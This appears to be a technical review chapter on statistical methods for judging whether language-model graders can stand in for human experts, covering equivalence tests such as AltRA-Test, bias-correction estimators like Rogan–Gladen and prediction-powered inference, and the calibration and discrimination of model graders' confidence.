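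The test needs a margin because, without one, a model would have to be significantly better than the experts to pass, and a model exactly as good as they are would almost always fail. In simulations by Calderon and colleagues, a model with the same error rate as the humans passed with fewer than 50 items when the margin, ε, was 0.2, but did not pass when ε was below 0.1.

The cost argument is a weaker defence of the specific value 0.2. Saving money is a reason someone might knowingly accept worse grades, but a pass then means that the grades are good enough for the price, which is easy to mistake for "as good as an expert's". Replacing a doctor also saves the same amount whether the grades go into a research dataset or decide who gets treatment, but a wrong grade can do much more harm when it decides treatment.

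It is also hard to see from the number how much worse a model may be. Take again experts who are each right 85% of the time on yes/no items and make independent errors, this time on a panel of three and with both answers equally common. If the model is right with probability a, the expected lead of an expert over the model works out as

d̄ = 0.70 × (0.85 − a)

The factor of 0.70 arises because one grader can be strictly closer than the other only when the two remaining experts agree, and those two are both right 70 percentage points more often than they are both wrong. A model that is right only 60% of the time trails by 0.175, which is within a margin of 0.2. It would usually fail on 100 items because the sample is too small, but it would pass on a few thousand. With a margin of 0.1, a model would have to be right more than about 71% of the time.

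Calderon and colleagues based their range of sensible margins on their results. Nearly every model they examined passed on nearly every dataset when the margin was above 0.3, and nearly every one failed when it was below 0.05. Within that range, the margin often determines whether a model passes, so a researcher who picks it after seeing the data can usually get the answer they want. It is safer to set the margin beforehand, based on how much loss the work can tolerate.

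### The panel equivalence test

In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) instead check whether replacing one person on a panel with a model changes how well the panel agrees. They call this a "Statistical Turing Test", after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell it from a human in conversation.

The test starts with Krippendorff's alpha for an all-human panel, then replaces each person in turn with the model and recalculates alpha. To estimate how much the figures vary, He and colleagues repeat this on hundreds of random samples of the items, a technique called bootstrapping. They then test whether the average difference in alpha between the human panel and the mixed panels lies within a margin. A model fails if it lowers or raises agreement too much.

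Two separate groups of people grade the same items, and the margin is a fraction, such as half, of the difference between their alphas. This is less arbitrary than choosing the margin directly, although the fraction is still a choice.

He and colleagues applied the test to GPT-4o mini on two tasks, rating films from 1 to 5 and judging the truth of political statements on a three-level scale. As a control, they also replaced people with random labels. The table gives the larger of the test's two p-values, which must be below 0.05 for a pass.

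| | Films | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| People on the panel | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with the model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| p-value, model | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| p-value, random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

The model passed the test on film ratings but failed it on political statements. He and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks, because judging truth takes knowledge and evidence, while film ratings follow widely shared tastes. They also found that the model avoided the ends of the truth scale.

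However, the figures for political statements don't support much of a conclusion. The model barely changed the panel's alpha, and random labels came closer to passing than the model did. Replacing one person on a panel of 43 makes little difference, whatever the replacement does. The margin also varied widely across repeated runs, with an average of 0.034 and a standard deviation of 0.030.

Another problem with the p-values is that the formula treats each bootstrap sample as a new observation, so the p-value can shrink just because more samples are drawn. On the film data, it tended to fall as the number of samples rose from 50 to 500. He and colleagues read this as increasing stability, but resampling the same 100 films adds no information about them. The pass on films is therefore less convincing than a p-value of 0.004 suggests.

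### AltRA-Test

Both tests require the same people to grade all, or at least many, of the items. Large projects often split the work among many graders, and some datasets don't record who gave which grade. Omar and colleagues found that 11 of their 20 datasets did not meet the requirements. Their AltRA-Test, published in November 2026, requires only that each item have three or more human grades, no matter who gave them. Its six authors include the three people who proposed the alternative annotator test.

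The test repeats the following steps several hundred times:

1. Draw a random sample of the items, with replacement.
2. For each item, draw three of its human grades at random.
3. Make a second panel by replacing one of the three with the model's grade.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel, R_h, and for the mixed panel, R_m.
5. Calculate R_m − R_h + ε, the change in agreement plus the margin.

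The model passes if this last figure is above zero in at least about 95% of the repetitions. For panels of three, the margin is

ε = 0.1 × (1 − R_h)

so the model may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. If people reach an alpha of 0.90, the mixed panel may drop only to 0.89. If they reach 0.60, it may drop to 0.56, and if they reach 0.20, to 0.12. For larger panels the margin shrinks in proportion, because one grader among ten affects alpha less than one among three.

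If a mixed panel may disagree a tenth more, the model itself may disagree somewhat more than that, because one of the panel's three pairs of graders still consists of two people. If the model uses each label as often as people do, it may disagree with people 15% more often than they disagree with each other. If experts are right 85% of the time, as in the example, the margin then admits models that are right about 80% of the time and so make a third more mistakes than the experts. This is still much stricter than the older test, which in the same example admits models that are right only 71% of the time with a margin of 0.1, and 56% with a margin of 0.2.

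Omar and colleagues checked AltRA-Test in simulations, where they knew the correct labels and controlled whether the model made more or fewer errors than the people. With 200 items, models that were better than people passed 98% of the time. Models that were worse passed about 1% of the time, averaged over those that were much worse and those that were slightly worse. In the hardest case, where both the people and the model made many errors and the model made slightly more, the model passed 8% of the time. Omar and colleagues also compared AltRA-Test with the two earlier tests, after changing the equivalence test so that it no longer penalized higher agreement. At equal rates of false passes, AltRA-Test accepted more of the better models than either earlier test.

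They then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, though not every model could handle every medium. With the default prompt, which tells the model to reason before it answers, 71 of the 201 model-dataset pairs passed (35.3%). In 49 of these, the model raised the panel's agreement. With each model's best prompt, 95 pairs passed (47.3%), but this count is generous because up to five attempts on the same items give a model several chances to pass by luck. With the best single method, a majority vote over three prompts, 41.3% passed.

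Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every text model passed on star ratings for restaurants, but none passed on the persuasiveness of arguments, the severity of hate speech or the intensity of loneliness. People agreed very closely about loneliness, with an alpha of 0.90, but the mixed panel's alpha was never above 0.69 with any model. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall, passing on 16 of 20 datasets using its best prompt for each. GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17, no more than the small open model Gemma 3 12B.

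Omar and colleagues could compare the test's verdicts with known labels for one dataset, CIFAR-10H, in which people and models sort small photographs into ten categories. The average person was right 94% of the time. Of the 45 combinations of model and prompt, 9 were at least that accurate, and 8 of those passed the test. None of the other 36 passed. This is encouraging, although all the passes came from three Gemini models, and the other models were well behind. CIFAR-10H is also an easy case for the test, because a panel of such accurate people is a good guide to the correct labels. Nobody has run a comparable check in expert grading, where known labels rarely exist.

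### How many items a test needs

Calderon and colleagues set a minimum of 30 items for their test. With a margin of 0.2, the best model on a dataset usually passed before 100 items if it passed at all, and with 0.1 it usually needed 100 to 150. In AltRA-Test's simulations, 100 items were enough to accept 88% of the better models. On its real data, models that passed with 300 items needed about 115 on average to pass.

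These numbers are for models that pass. If a model fails on 100 items, it may be too poor a grader or the sample may be too small, and the result alone is not enough to tell which. Yes/no grades need more items than finer scales because chance agreement is higher. With two labels, only 82% of the better models passed AltRA-Test, even with 200 items.

Expert grading for these tests is affordable in many fields. At the rates in *LexRubric*, three legal experts could grade 100 items for $450. Grading research reports would cost much more if each one takes an expert half a day to assess.

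The choice of test can matter as much as the number of items. Omar and colleagues compared AltRA-Test with the older alternative annotator test on nine datasets that suited both, using a margin of 0.1. Almost the same number of models passed each test, 44 and 42 out of 94, but the two tests gave the same result in only 68 cases (a kappa of about 0.44). On a set of ironic texts, nine models passed AltRA-Test and none passed the older test. On a set about the safety of chatbot conversations, four passed AltRA-Test and nine passed the older test. Passing one test is therefore better evidence when the margin is tight and the model also passes a second test.

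### Mistaken, unreliable and divided panels

All three tests compare a model with people, so none of them can show that its grades are correct. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels, the best possible grader under their test always reproduces the panel's majority vote. If the majority is wrong about an item, a model that gets it right scores lower on that item than a person who makes the same mistake. Omar and colleagues simulated people who tended to make the same error on the same item. AltRA-Test accepted every better model when the model shared this tendency, but only 91% of them when it didn't, because the model's correct answers counted as disagreement.

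Passing a test means less when the human graders are weak. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately choose poor graders so that a model beats them, and they tell researchers to report how well the graders agreed. AltRA-Test also becomes easier to pass as agreement falls, because its margin grows. In the simulations, a model that gave random labels never passed when the human graders' alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed 6% to 12% of the time when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and 62% to 92% of the time when alpha was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues therefore advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2.

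Some of the passes they report fall below that line. With their best prompts, all seven audio models passed on a set of synthetic speech ratings where the human raters' alpha was 0.05. Replacing a person there would change little, but the raters agreed so little that there was hardly any shared judgement to preserve. The two datasets He and colleagues used also had alphas below 0.2.

A panel may also disagree because its members hold different views. Omar and colleagues simulated a panel with a larger and a smaller group that disagreed about the correct label. Models that followed the larger group usually passed, even when they made somewhat more errors than the people, but when the larger group dominated, models that followed the smaller one rarely passed, even with fewer errors. On the Thai bar question that split the examiners, a model that always took the majority reading would have the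 same advantage.

One way to detect this is to run the test separately for each group. The set of chatbot conversations has safety ratings from 123 people, whom Omar and colleagues divided into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed on the whole panel, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others. These failures were all narrow, and with 13 tests per model, a few could be due to chance.

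Another option is a two-sided version of AltRA-Test, which rejects models that make a panel agree too much as well as too little. It suits studies where the variety of human opinion matters, but it needs far more data. With 300 items, it accepted only about half of the simulated models that made exactly as many errors as the people.

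## Correcting a model's grades with a small set of expert labels

A model that is not good enough to replace an expert can still save experts some work. The model grades every answer, experts grade a random sample of them, and comparing the two sets of grades on that sample shows how far off the model's overall result is. This approach, called bias correction, suits questions about totals, such as what share of an AI system's answers are acceptable. It can correct a gap like the one in the study of Colombian law, where the model was much harsher than the experts.

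### Why more model grades do not help

Suppose two AI systems are equally good, but a model grader passes 2 percentage points more of one system's answers because they are longer. With 100 answers from each system, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so nobody would notice the 2-point gap. With 10,000 from each, the standard error is about 0.7 points and the gap looks highly significant, because grading more answers reduces random error but not bias.

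In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found that significance tests on raw model grades produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scales, the risk was highest when the model's agreement with people was "almost perfect", probably because a small bias is easier to detect when the grader makes little random error. In one demonstration, a real model grader with "substantial" agreement produced a clear but false finding, even though the set-up included several model graders, a held-out set and two human raters.

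*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a grader that agrees with the correct labels 90% of the time can still overstate or understate a system's pass rate by up to 10 points. This bias can differ between systems, so without further assumptions the raw grades reliably rank only systems that are more than 20 points apart. In an extreme case, the ranking is reversed. Suppose a grader uses its own answers to yes/no questions as the key, and every system tested gets every question right that the grader does, plus some others. Each extra correct answer is then marked wrong, so the best system gets the lowest score.

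### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

The oldest correction comes from medicine, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen worked out in 1978 how to use a screening test that makes mistakes to estimate the share of people who have a disease. The same arithmetic works for a model that grades answers pass or fail.

Let θ be the true share of good answers and p the share that the model passes. The model passes good answers at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and it wrongly passes bad ones at a rate of 1 minus its specificity, so

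p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a model passes 60% of answers and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. The true share of good answers is then (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60, or 50%. Out of 1,000 answers, 500 are good and the model passes 450 of them. It also passes 150 of the 500 bad ones, for a total of 600, or 60%.

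If specificity is really 0.60, the same pass rate gives 0.20 / 0.50, or 40%. A 10-point error in specificity therefore moves the result by 10 points, and small samples easily produce errors of that size. If experts label 50 bad answers, a specificity estimate of 0.70 has a standard error of about 6.5 points.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a grader with these error rates, the raw pass rate is too high when fewer than 75% of the answers are good and too low when more are. Subtracting a fixed amount from every pass rate therefore would not correct the error. The model's mistakes also shrink the differences between systems, so a true gap of 10 points between two pass rates appears as a gap of only 6.

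Correcting a model's grades can give a less precise estimate than using the experts' labels alone. Suppose experts label 100 answers, half of them good, and the model has the error rates above. Even with unlimited model grades, the 95% confidence interval around the Rogan–Gladen estimate is about 13 points either way, compared with about 10 points either way for the experts' 100 labels alone. When half the answers are good and the model is equally accurate on good and bad ones, this method is more precise than the experts' labels alone only if the model is right more than 85% of the time. Lee and colleagues tested seven models on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on pairs of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

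### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method doesn't need sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the model's result for all the work and add the average difference between the experts' grades and the model's on the sample:

estimate = model's pass rate on everything + (experts' pass rate on the sample − model's pass rate on the sample)

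Suppose the model passes 60% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 200, it passes 62% and the experts pass 51%, so it is 11 points too lenient. The estimate is therefore that experts would pass 60 − 11 = 49% of all 10,000. This is 2 points below the experts' figure for the sample because the model passed 2 points more of the sample than of the whole set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly better answers.

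The method assumes nothing about how the model works or how good it is. But if the model is a poor grader, its errors add noise, and the result can be less precise than the experts' labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this with a tuning parameter, λ, that sets how much weight the model gets:

estimate = experts' pass rate on the sample + λ × (model's pass rate on everything − model's pass rate on the sample)

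With λ = 0 only the experts' labels count, and with λ = 1 this is the original method. If the model in the example has the error rates given above, the best value is about 0.6 and the estimate becomes 51 − 0.6 × 2 = 49.8%. The data determine λ, and with enough labels the tuned version is essentially never worse than using λ = 0 or λ = 1. With very few labels, λ becomes unreliable, and Arawjo's software does not report a result based on fewer than 15 labels.

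### How many expert labels a model saves

The saving depends on the correlation, ρ, between the model's grades and the experts'. With unlimited model grades, the only remaining uncertainty comes from the labelled sample. There, the quantity that varies from item to item is the expert's grade minus λ times the model's, and its variance is

Var(expert) − 2λ × Cov(expert, model) + λ² × Var(model)

This variance is smallest when λ = Cov(expert, model) / Var(model), where it equals Var(expert) × (1 − ρ²). Without the model, it would be Var(expert). The number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so using the model reduces that number by a fraction of ρ².

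Suppose half the work is good and the model is right 80% of the time on good and bad work alike. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the expert's grades and the model's grades each have a variance of 0.25. The expert and the model agree on a pass for 40% of the items, so the covariance is 0.40 − 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.15. The correlation is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6, so using the model's grades saves at most 0.6² = 36% of the expert labels. A model that is right 90% of the time has a correlation of 0.8 with the expert and saves at most 64%.

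The table shows how many expert labels each method needs to match the precision of 100 expert labels used alone. It assumes that half the work is good and that model grades are unlimited.

| Model is right | Tuned prediction-powered | Original prediction-powered | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84 | 120 | 525 |
| 80% | 64 | 80 | 178 |
| 90% | 36 | 40 | 56 |
| 95% | 19 | 20 | 23 |

Rogan–Gladen does worst because it uses the expert labels only to estimate the model's error rates, not to estimate the share of good work directly.

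In practice, model grades are cheap but not unlimited. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many expert labels a study needs. To match the precision of n\* expert labels with N model grades, it needs

n = N / [1 + (N/n\* − 1) / (1 − ρ²)]

When ρ² is 0.70, 65 expert labels combined with 2,000 model grades give the same precision as 200 expert labels alone. Adding more model grades hardly helps, because the number of expert labels needed cannot fall below 200 × 0.30 = 60. The researcher has to know ρ² in advance, usually from a pilot study. Arawjo suggests that a model is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and grades too poorly if ρ² is below 0.2.

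### The limit for grading strong systems

People often most want to grade the best AI systems, but bias correction saves fewer expert labels on those systems. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a model grader is no more accurate than the system it grades, bias correction cannot cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

The theorem applies to pass/fail grades. Let b be the share of the system's answers that are truly good and A the share that the model grader labels correctly. If A is at least 0.5 and no greater than b, then ρ² is at most 0.5. The theorem assumes that experts label a random sample and that the correction is unbiased, meaning right on average. Under these conditions, Dorner and colleagues also prove that no unbiased method is more precise than tuned prediction-powered inference.

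An example shows why the limit exists. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are good and 100 bad, and a model grades 90% of them correctly. The model makes 100 mistakes, as many as there are bad answers. At best, it marks all 100 bad answers as bad, along with 100 good ones, so only half of the answers it marks as bad are bad, and ρ² is 0.44. If the model is right 90% of the time on good and bad answers alike, ρ² is 0.39. If it marks every answer as good, it is still right on 90% of them but saves no expert labels.

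In the earlier example, a grader with 90% accuracy reduced the number of expert labels needed by 64%, more than the limit of half. The limit did not apply because only half of the work was good, so bad work was five times as common as the grader's mistakes. The theorem therefore matters less for grading student essays when 40% of them fail than for grading a leading AI system that is rarely wrong.

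Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible savings in labels on real data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they used the grading model's own answers as the answer key. The saving was below half, and often much smaller, except when the strongest models of the time graded the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, the saving with GPT-4 as the grader came close to half for some systems but never reached it. Letting a grader give a probability instead of a pass or fail helped somewhat, but the saving was still below half when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5. Those models are now old, but the theorem applies equally to current ones because it depends only on how a grader compares with the system it grades.

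A grader that makes fewer mistakes than the system it grades can save more than half of the expert labels. If it makes half as many mistakes, it can save up to three quarters. A grader can be more accurate than the system when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when there is enough data to train a specialised grader. The limit of half also applies to crowd workers who are less accurate than the system.

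### Comparisons of the methods

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that, for pass-or-fail grades and large samples, the order in the table always holds: tuned prediction-powered inference is the most precise, then the original version, then Rogan–Gladen. They also compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They treated a random tenth of the votes, 41 to 49 per pair of models, as the labelled sample and repeated this 1,000 times with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as graders. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate had these average widths:

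| Method | Width, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Tuned prediction-powered | 27–30 |
| Original prediction-powered | 35–44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 |

The Rogan–Gladen intervals were too wide to be useful, covering most of the range from 0 to 100%. Intervals from uncorrected grades were misleading, and for some combinations of grader and models they never contained the true win rate.

However, the standard formula gives an interval about 24 to 26 points wide from the human votes alone, so even the best correction did not narrow it. The graders were too weak to help, with sensitivity and specificity adding up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is chance and 2 is perfect. That corresponds to a ρ² of about 0.02 to 0.2.

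For grades on a scale, Chen and colleagues found that the intervals can be narrower if the correction separately estimates the expert grade that each of the model's marks corresponds to. This helps when, for example, the step from 4 to 5 represents a much larger improvement than the step from 3 to 4.

Another option is to accept a small bias in return for less random error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the pass rate and the grader's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within a range that is plausible given the expert labels. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version that divides the items by the grader's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%, and both versions helped most when labels were scarce. Dorner and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply here because the method is biased, but the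 gains are still modest.

### Reusing a correction on another system

Someone who grades new AI systems every month would like to pay for expert labels once and reuse them. Whether reusing them works depends on what changes between systems.

Rogan–Gladen still works when the only difference between the labelled set and a new system's answers is the share that are good, but prediction-powered inference does not. For example, the earlier grader, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, passes 75% of a labelled set in which 75% of the answers are good, because its two kinds of mistake cancel out. Prediction-powered inference therefore makes no correction, and it gives an estimate of 60% for a new system with 50% good answers. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 50%. Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen for this reason, despite its wider intervals.

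But the grader's error rates may also differ between systems, for example because one system's mistakes are harder to spot or because a model favours its own answers. Suppose a second system also gives 50% good answers, but the grader's specificity on its answers is 0.60. The grader passes 65% of them, and correcting this with the grader's error rates on the first system gives (0.65 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 58%. The two equally good systems appear 8 points apart after correction, compared with 5 points in the raw grades. Rogan–Gladen divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (Youden's J), so it magnifies such errors more when the grader is poorer.

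*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can go. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives the estimates of Gemma's lead with Mistral Large as the grader.

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one correction for both systems | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
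| Rogan–Gladen, separate corrections | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered, separate corrections | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction turned a small lead into an apparently certain deficit of 33 points. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, where it was barely better than guessing. Tuned prediction-powered inference got the direction right but estimated the lead at three times its true size, and its interval did not contain the true value.

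Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between the two values before trusting a shared correction. A large difference is a clear warning, but a shared correction can mislead even when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the differences in J were not statistically significant, and the two systems were within 0.3 points of each other. The shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 or 8.9 points behind, depending on the grader, and both intervals excluded zero. Checking J also takes expert labels for each system, which uses up part of the saving.

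### When the grades alone cannot reveal a bias

Some researchers try to remove bias without expert labels. For a grader that seems to prefer long answers, they add answer length to the statistical model that turns pairwise comparisons into quality scores, then subtract the estimated effect of length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that this cannot work with comparisons alone.

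The usual model assumes that the grader's preference for answer A over answer B depends on

quality of A − quality of B + c × (length of A − length of B)

where c is the strength of the bias. Suppose a grader consistently prefers the long answers in a set to the short ones. Perhaps the long answers are better and c is zero, or perhaps all the answers are equally good and c is large. Both explanations predict exactly the same verdicts. Each answer has one fixed length, so anything the model attributes to length it could equally attribute to quality. On 48 sets of real judgements, every value of c fitted equally well, and 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

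Software will still produce a "debiased" score because it is built to assume that quality and length are unrelated. The score is reasonable when that is true, but when longer answers are in fact better, the correction removes some of their real advantage.

Xu and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with length bias. If the evaluator can present the same content in a long and a short version, comparing them reveals the bias, because length varies while quality stays fixed. Otherwise, the evaluator can use a small set of items with trusted labels to check whether the correction brings the grades closer to the experts'. With ten or more such items, this check never wrongly approved a correction in 6,000 trial decisions. Position bias is easier to deal with, because the evaluator can show the grader any pair in both orders.

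### Choosing what the experts label

The methods above assume that experts label a random sample of answers. If experts label only the answers that look doubtful, and the researcher treats these as a random sample, the correction will be wrong because the model makes more mistakes on doubtful answers than on the rest.

Experts can still label doubtful items more often than others if the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) give each item a known chance of going to an expert and divide its correction by that chance. They prove that the chance should be proportional to the square root of the model's expected squared error on the item, and that experts should label every item whose expected error is above a certain threshold. If a model is wrong on 4% of easy items and 36% of hard ones, the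 square roots are 0.2 and 0.6, so experts should label hard items three times as often. The correction from each labelled easy item then counts three times as much as one from a hard item. The method has no advantage over choosing items at random if the model is equally likely to be wrong on all of them. It also requires a way to predict where the model will be wrong, and the model's own confidence may not be a good guide.

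Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive what share of the work, chosen at random, experts should label for a given budget. Suppose an expert grade costs $1.50, as in *LexRubric*, a model grade costs one cent, and half the work is good. If the model is right 90% of the time, the original prediction-powered method does best when experts label about 7% of the items. At 80% accuracy, the best share is 16%, and at 70%, the model isn't worth using with that method.

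A simpler approach is to divide the items into groups and have experts label more of them where the model is less reliable. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects. In an example with two groups of 500 items, where ρ² is 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other, the best split is 33 labels in the first and 61 in the second, or 94 in all. Labelling both groups at the same rate would take about 101 for the same precision. An uneven split saved at most 12.9% of the labels in the cases Kim examined, and a bad one can require far more. With 150 labels in the group where the model is reliable and 45 in the other, the experts would label twice as many items for the same precision.

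When evaluators compare many AI systems, they often use the results so far to choose which pair to show people next. Most correction methods assume that earlier verdicts don't affect this choice. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends prediction-powered inference to rankings built from pairs chosen this way.

Sometimes the goal is to measure how well the model agrees with experts, as in the studies described earlier. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh et al., 2026) draws 20 random subsets of the items and calculates how well the model agrees with other models on each. Experts then label the subset on which this agreement is closest to its value for the full set. Compared with using a single random subset, this reduced the average error by 18.7% and the number of labels needed by 32.5%. The method works only if disagreement between models is a reasonable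 guide to disagreement between models and experts, so errors that all the models share could make the estimate wrong.

### Expert errors and individual grades

All these methods treat the experts' labels as correct. If the experts pass 5 percentage points more answers than they should, the corrected pass rate will be about 5 points too high, however many labels they provide.

Correction also changes only the overall result, not the individual grades. In the first example, the model passed 600 of 1,000 answers and the correction lowered the estimate to 500. The model still passed 150 bad answers and failed 50 good ones, and the corrected estimate doesn't show which ones. That estimate is enough for a company that wants to know how often its legal assistant is right. It doesn't help a student whose good essay the model failed, or a lawyer who relies on an answer the model passed, which still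 has a one-in-four chance of being bad.

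## Whether a model can tell which of its grades to trust

An evaluator can improve individual grades, which bias correction leaves unchanged, by accepting the model's grade where its confidence is high and sending the remaining items to experts. Researchers call this selective grading, and some tools already support it. *Pensieve Grader* (2025), a platform for marking handwritten science and mathematics, labels each grade as high, medium or low confidence, so an instructor can accept every grade on homework but review the less certain ones on an exam. Selective grading only helps if the model is wrong more often when its confidence is low.

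### Calibration

Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the grader is right. Of the grades given with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. To check this, one runs the model on a held-out set, sorts its grades into groups by confidence, and works out what share of each group is correct. The result is a reliability table, like this one for an invented grader:

| Stated confidence | Grades | Correct | Share correct | Gap, in points |
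|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 |
| 85% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 15 |
| 65% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 5 |

This grader is overconfident in every group. Its average confidence is 86%, but it is right on 146 of the 200 items, or 73%. If a school accepted the grades given with 95% confidence, expecting 5% to be wrong, 20% of them would be wrong.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap weighted by the number of grades in each group. Here it is 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.2 × 5 = 13 points, or 0.13.

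### Sorting right grades from wrong ones

A grader that reports 80% confidence in every grade and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for deciding which grades to send to experts. That requires discrimination, which means that correct grades have higher confidence than wrong ones. The standard measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct grade has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The grader in the table scores 0.60.

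A real grader's confidence can be well calibrated yet nearly useless for telling which of its grades are right. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B compare pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, and it agreed with people on 80% of them. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.073 but an AUROC of 0.47, which is no better than chance. The probability the model assigned to its verdict was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.138, but had an AUROC of 0.74. Anyone choosing between the two measures by calibration alone would have picked the stated confidence, even though it could not separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

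Poor calibration is also easier to repair. In the invented example, replacing 95% with 80%, 85% with 70% and 65% with 60% would be enough. But as Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, an adjustment that keeps the grades in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged. In the top group, 20% of grades would still be wrong, and no threshold would yield a set of grades that are 90% correct.

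### Measurements of model graders' confidence

In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to measure a model's confidence in its grades: asking the model to state its confidence, running it five times and counting how often it gave the same verdict, and reading the probability of the word "yes" or "no" in its output. Seven open models judged whether students' science answers met items on a rubric. Stated confidence was the best calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.166, against 0.229 for repeated runs and 0.235 for word probabilities.

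Repeated runs cost five times as much and did worse because the models mostly repeated their mistakes. All five runs agreed on 89.5% of the items, but the majority verdicts were right only 69% to 78% of the time.

None of the three sources of confidence separated correct grades from wrong ones well. Average AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.66, and on two of the three datasets the larger models' word probabilities did slightly better than their stated confidence. If at most 5% of the accepted grades were allowed to be wrong, the best-calibrated model, GPT-OSS-120B, could keep only 11.5% of its grades on a set of short science answers. The highest share for any model was 19.5%.

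Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) report in *CHiL(L)Grader* that their system could grade 35% to 65% of short student answers automatically. It adjusts the model's confidence and learns from teachers' corrections. However, their standard was a quadratic-weighted kappa of at least 0.80, a measure that gives only a small penalty to grades that are slightly off.

Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra descriptions of 500 three-sided dice and asked it to predict 100 rolls of each and state its confidence from 0 to 100. Its confidence averaged 91 when the description contained no information and 0.4 when the only information was that the die was weighted, although the predictions were equally far off in both cases. The model was also overconfident when it predicted how 100 people would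 label pairs of sentences, a task closer to grading than predicting dice rolls. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on answering questions and found that newer models were not always better calibrated, though two of them scored better than a human tester.

Some methods do make a model's confidence more reliable. For pairwise comparisons, Badshah and colleagues show the model each pair in both orders and average the probabilities. If a model gives an answer a 95% probability of being better when it comes first but only 15% when it comes second, the average is 55%, which correctly shows almost no preference. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, which not every commercial model provides.

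In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) tried to imitate a varied group of people by running the model several times, each time with example judgements from a different person, and averaging the results. On one set of chatbot answers, this cut GPT-4 Turbo's ECE from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72. But examples with random labels did almost as well (ECE 0.113, AUROC 0.71), so most of the improvement seems to come from averaging over different prompts.

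Another approach is to replace the model's own confidence with an outside check. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), the share of an answer's claims that passed verification had an expected calibration error of 0.093, compared with 0.139 for the answering models' stated confidence (lower is better).

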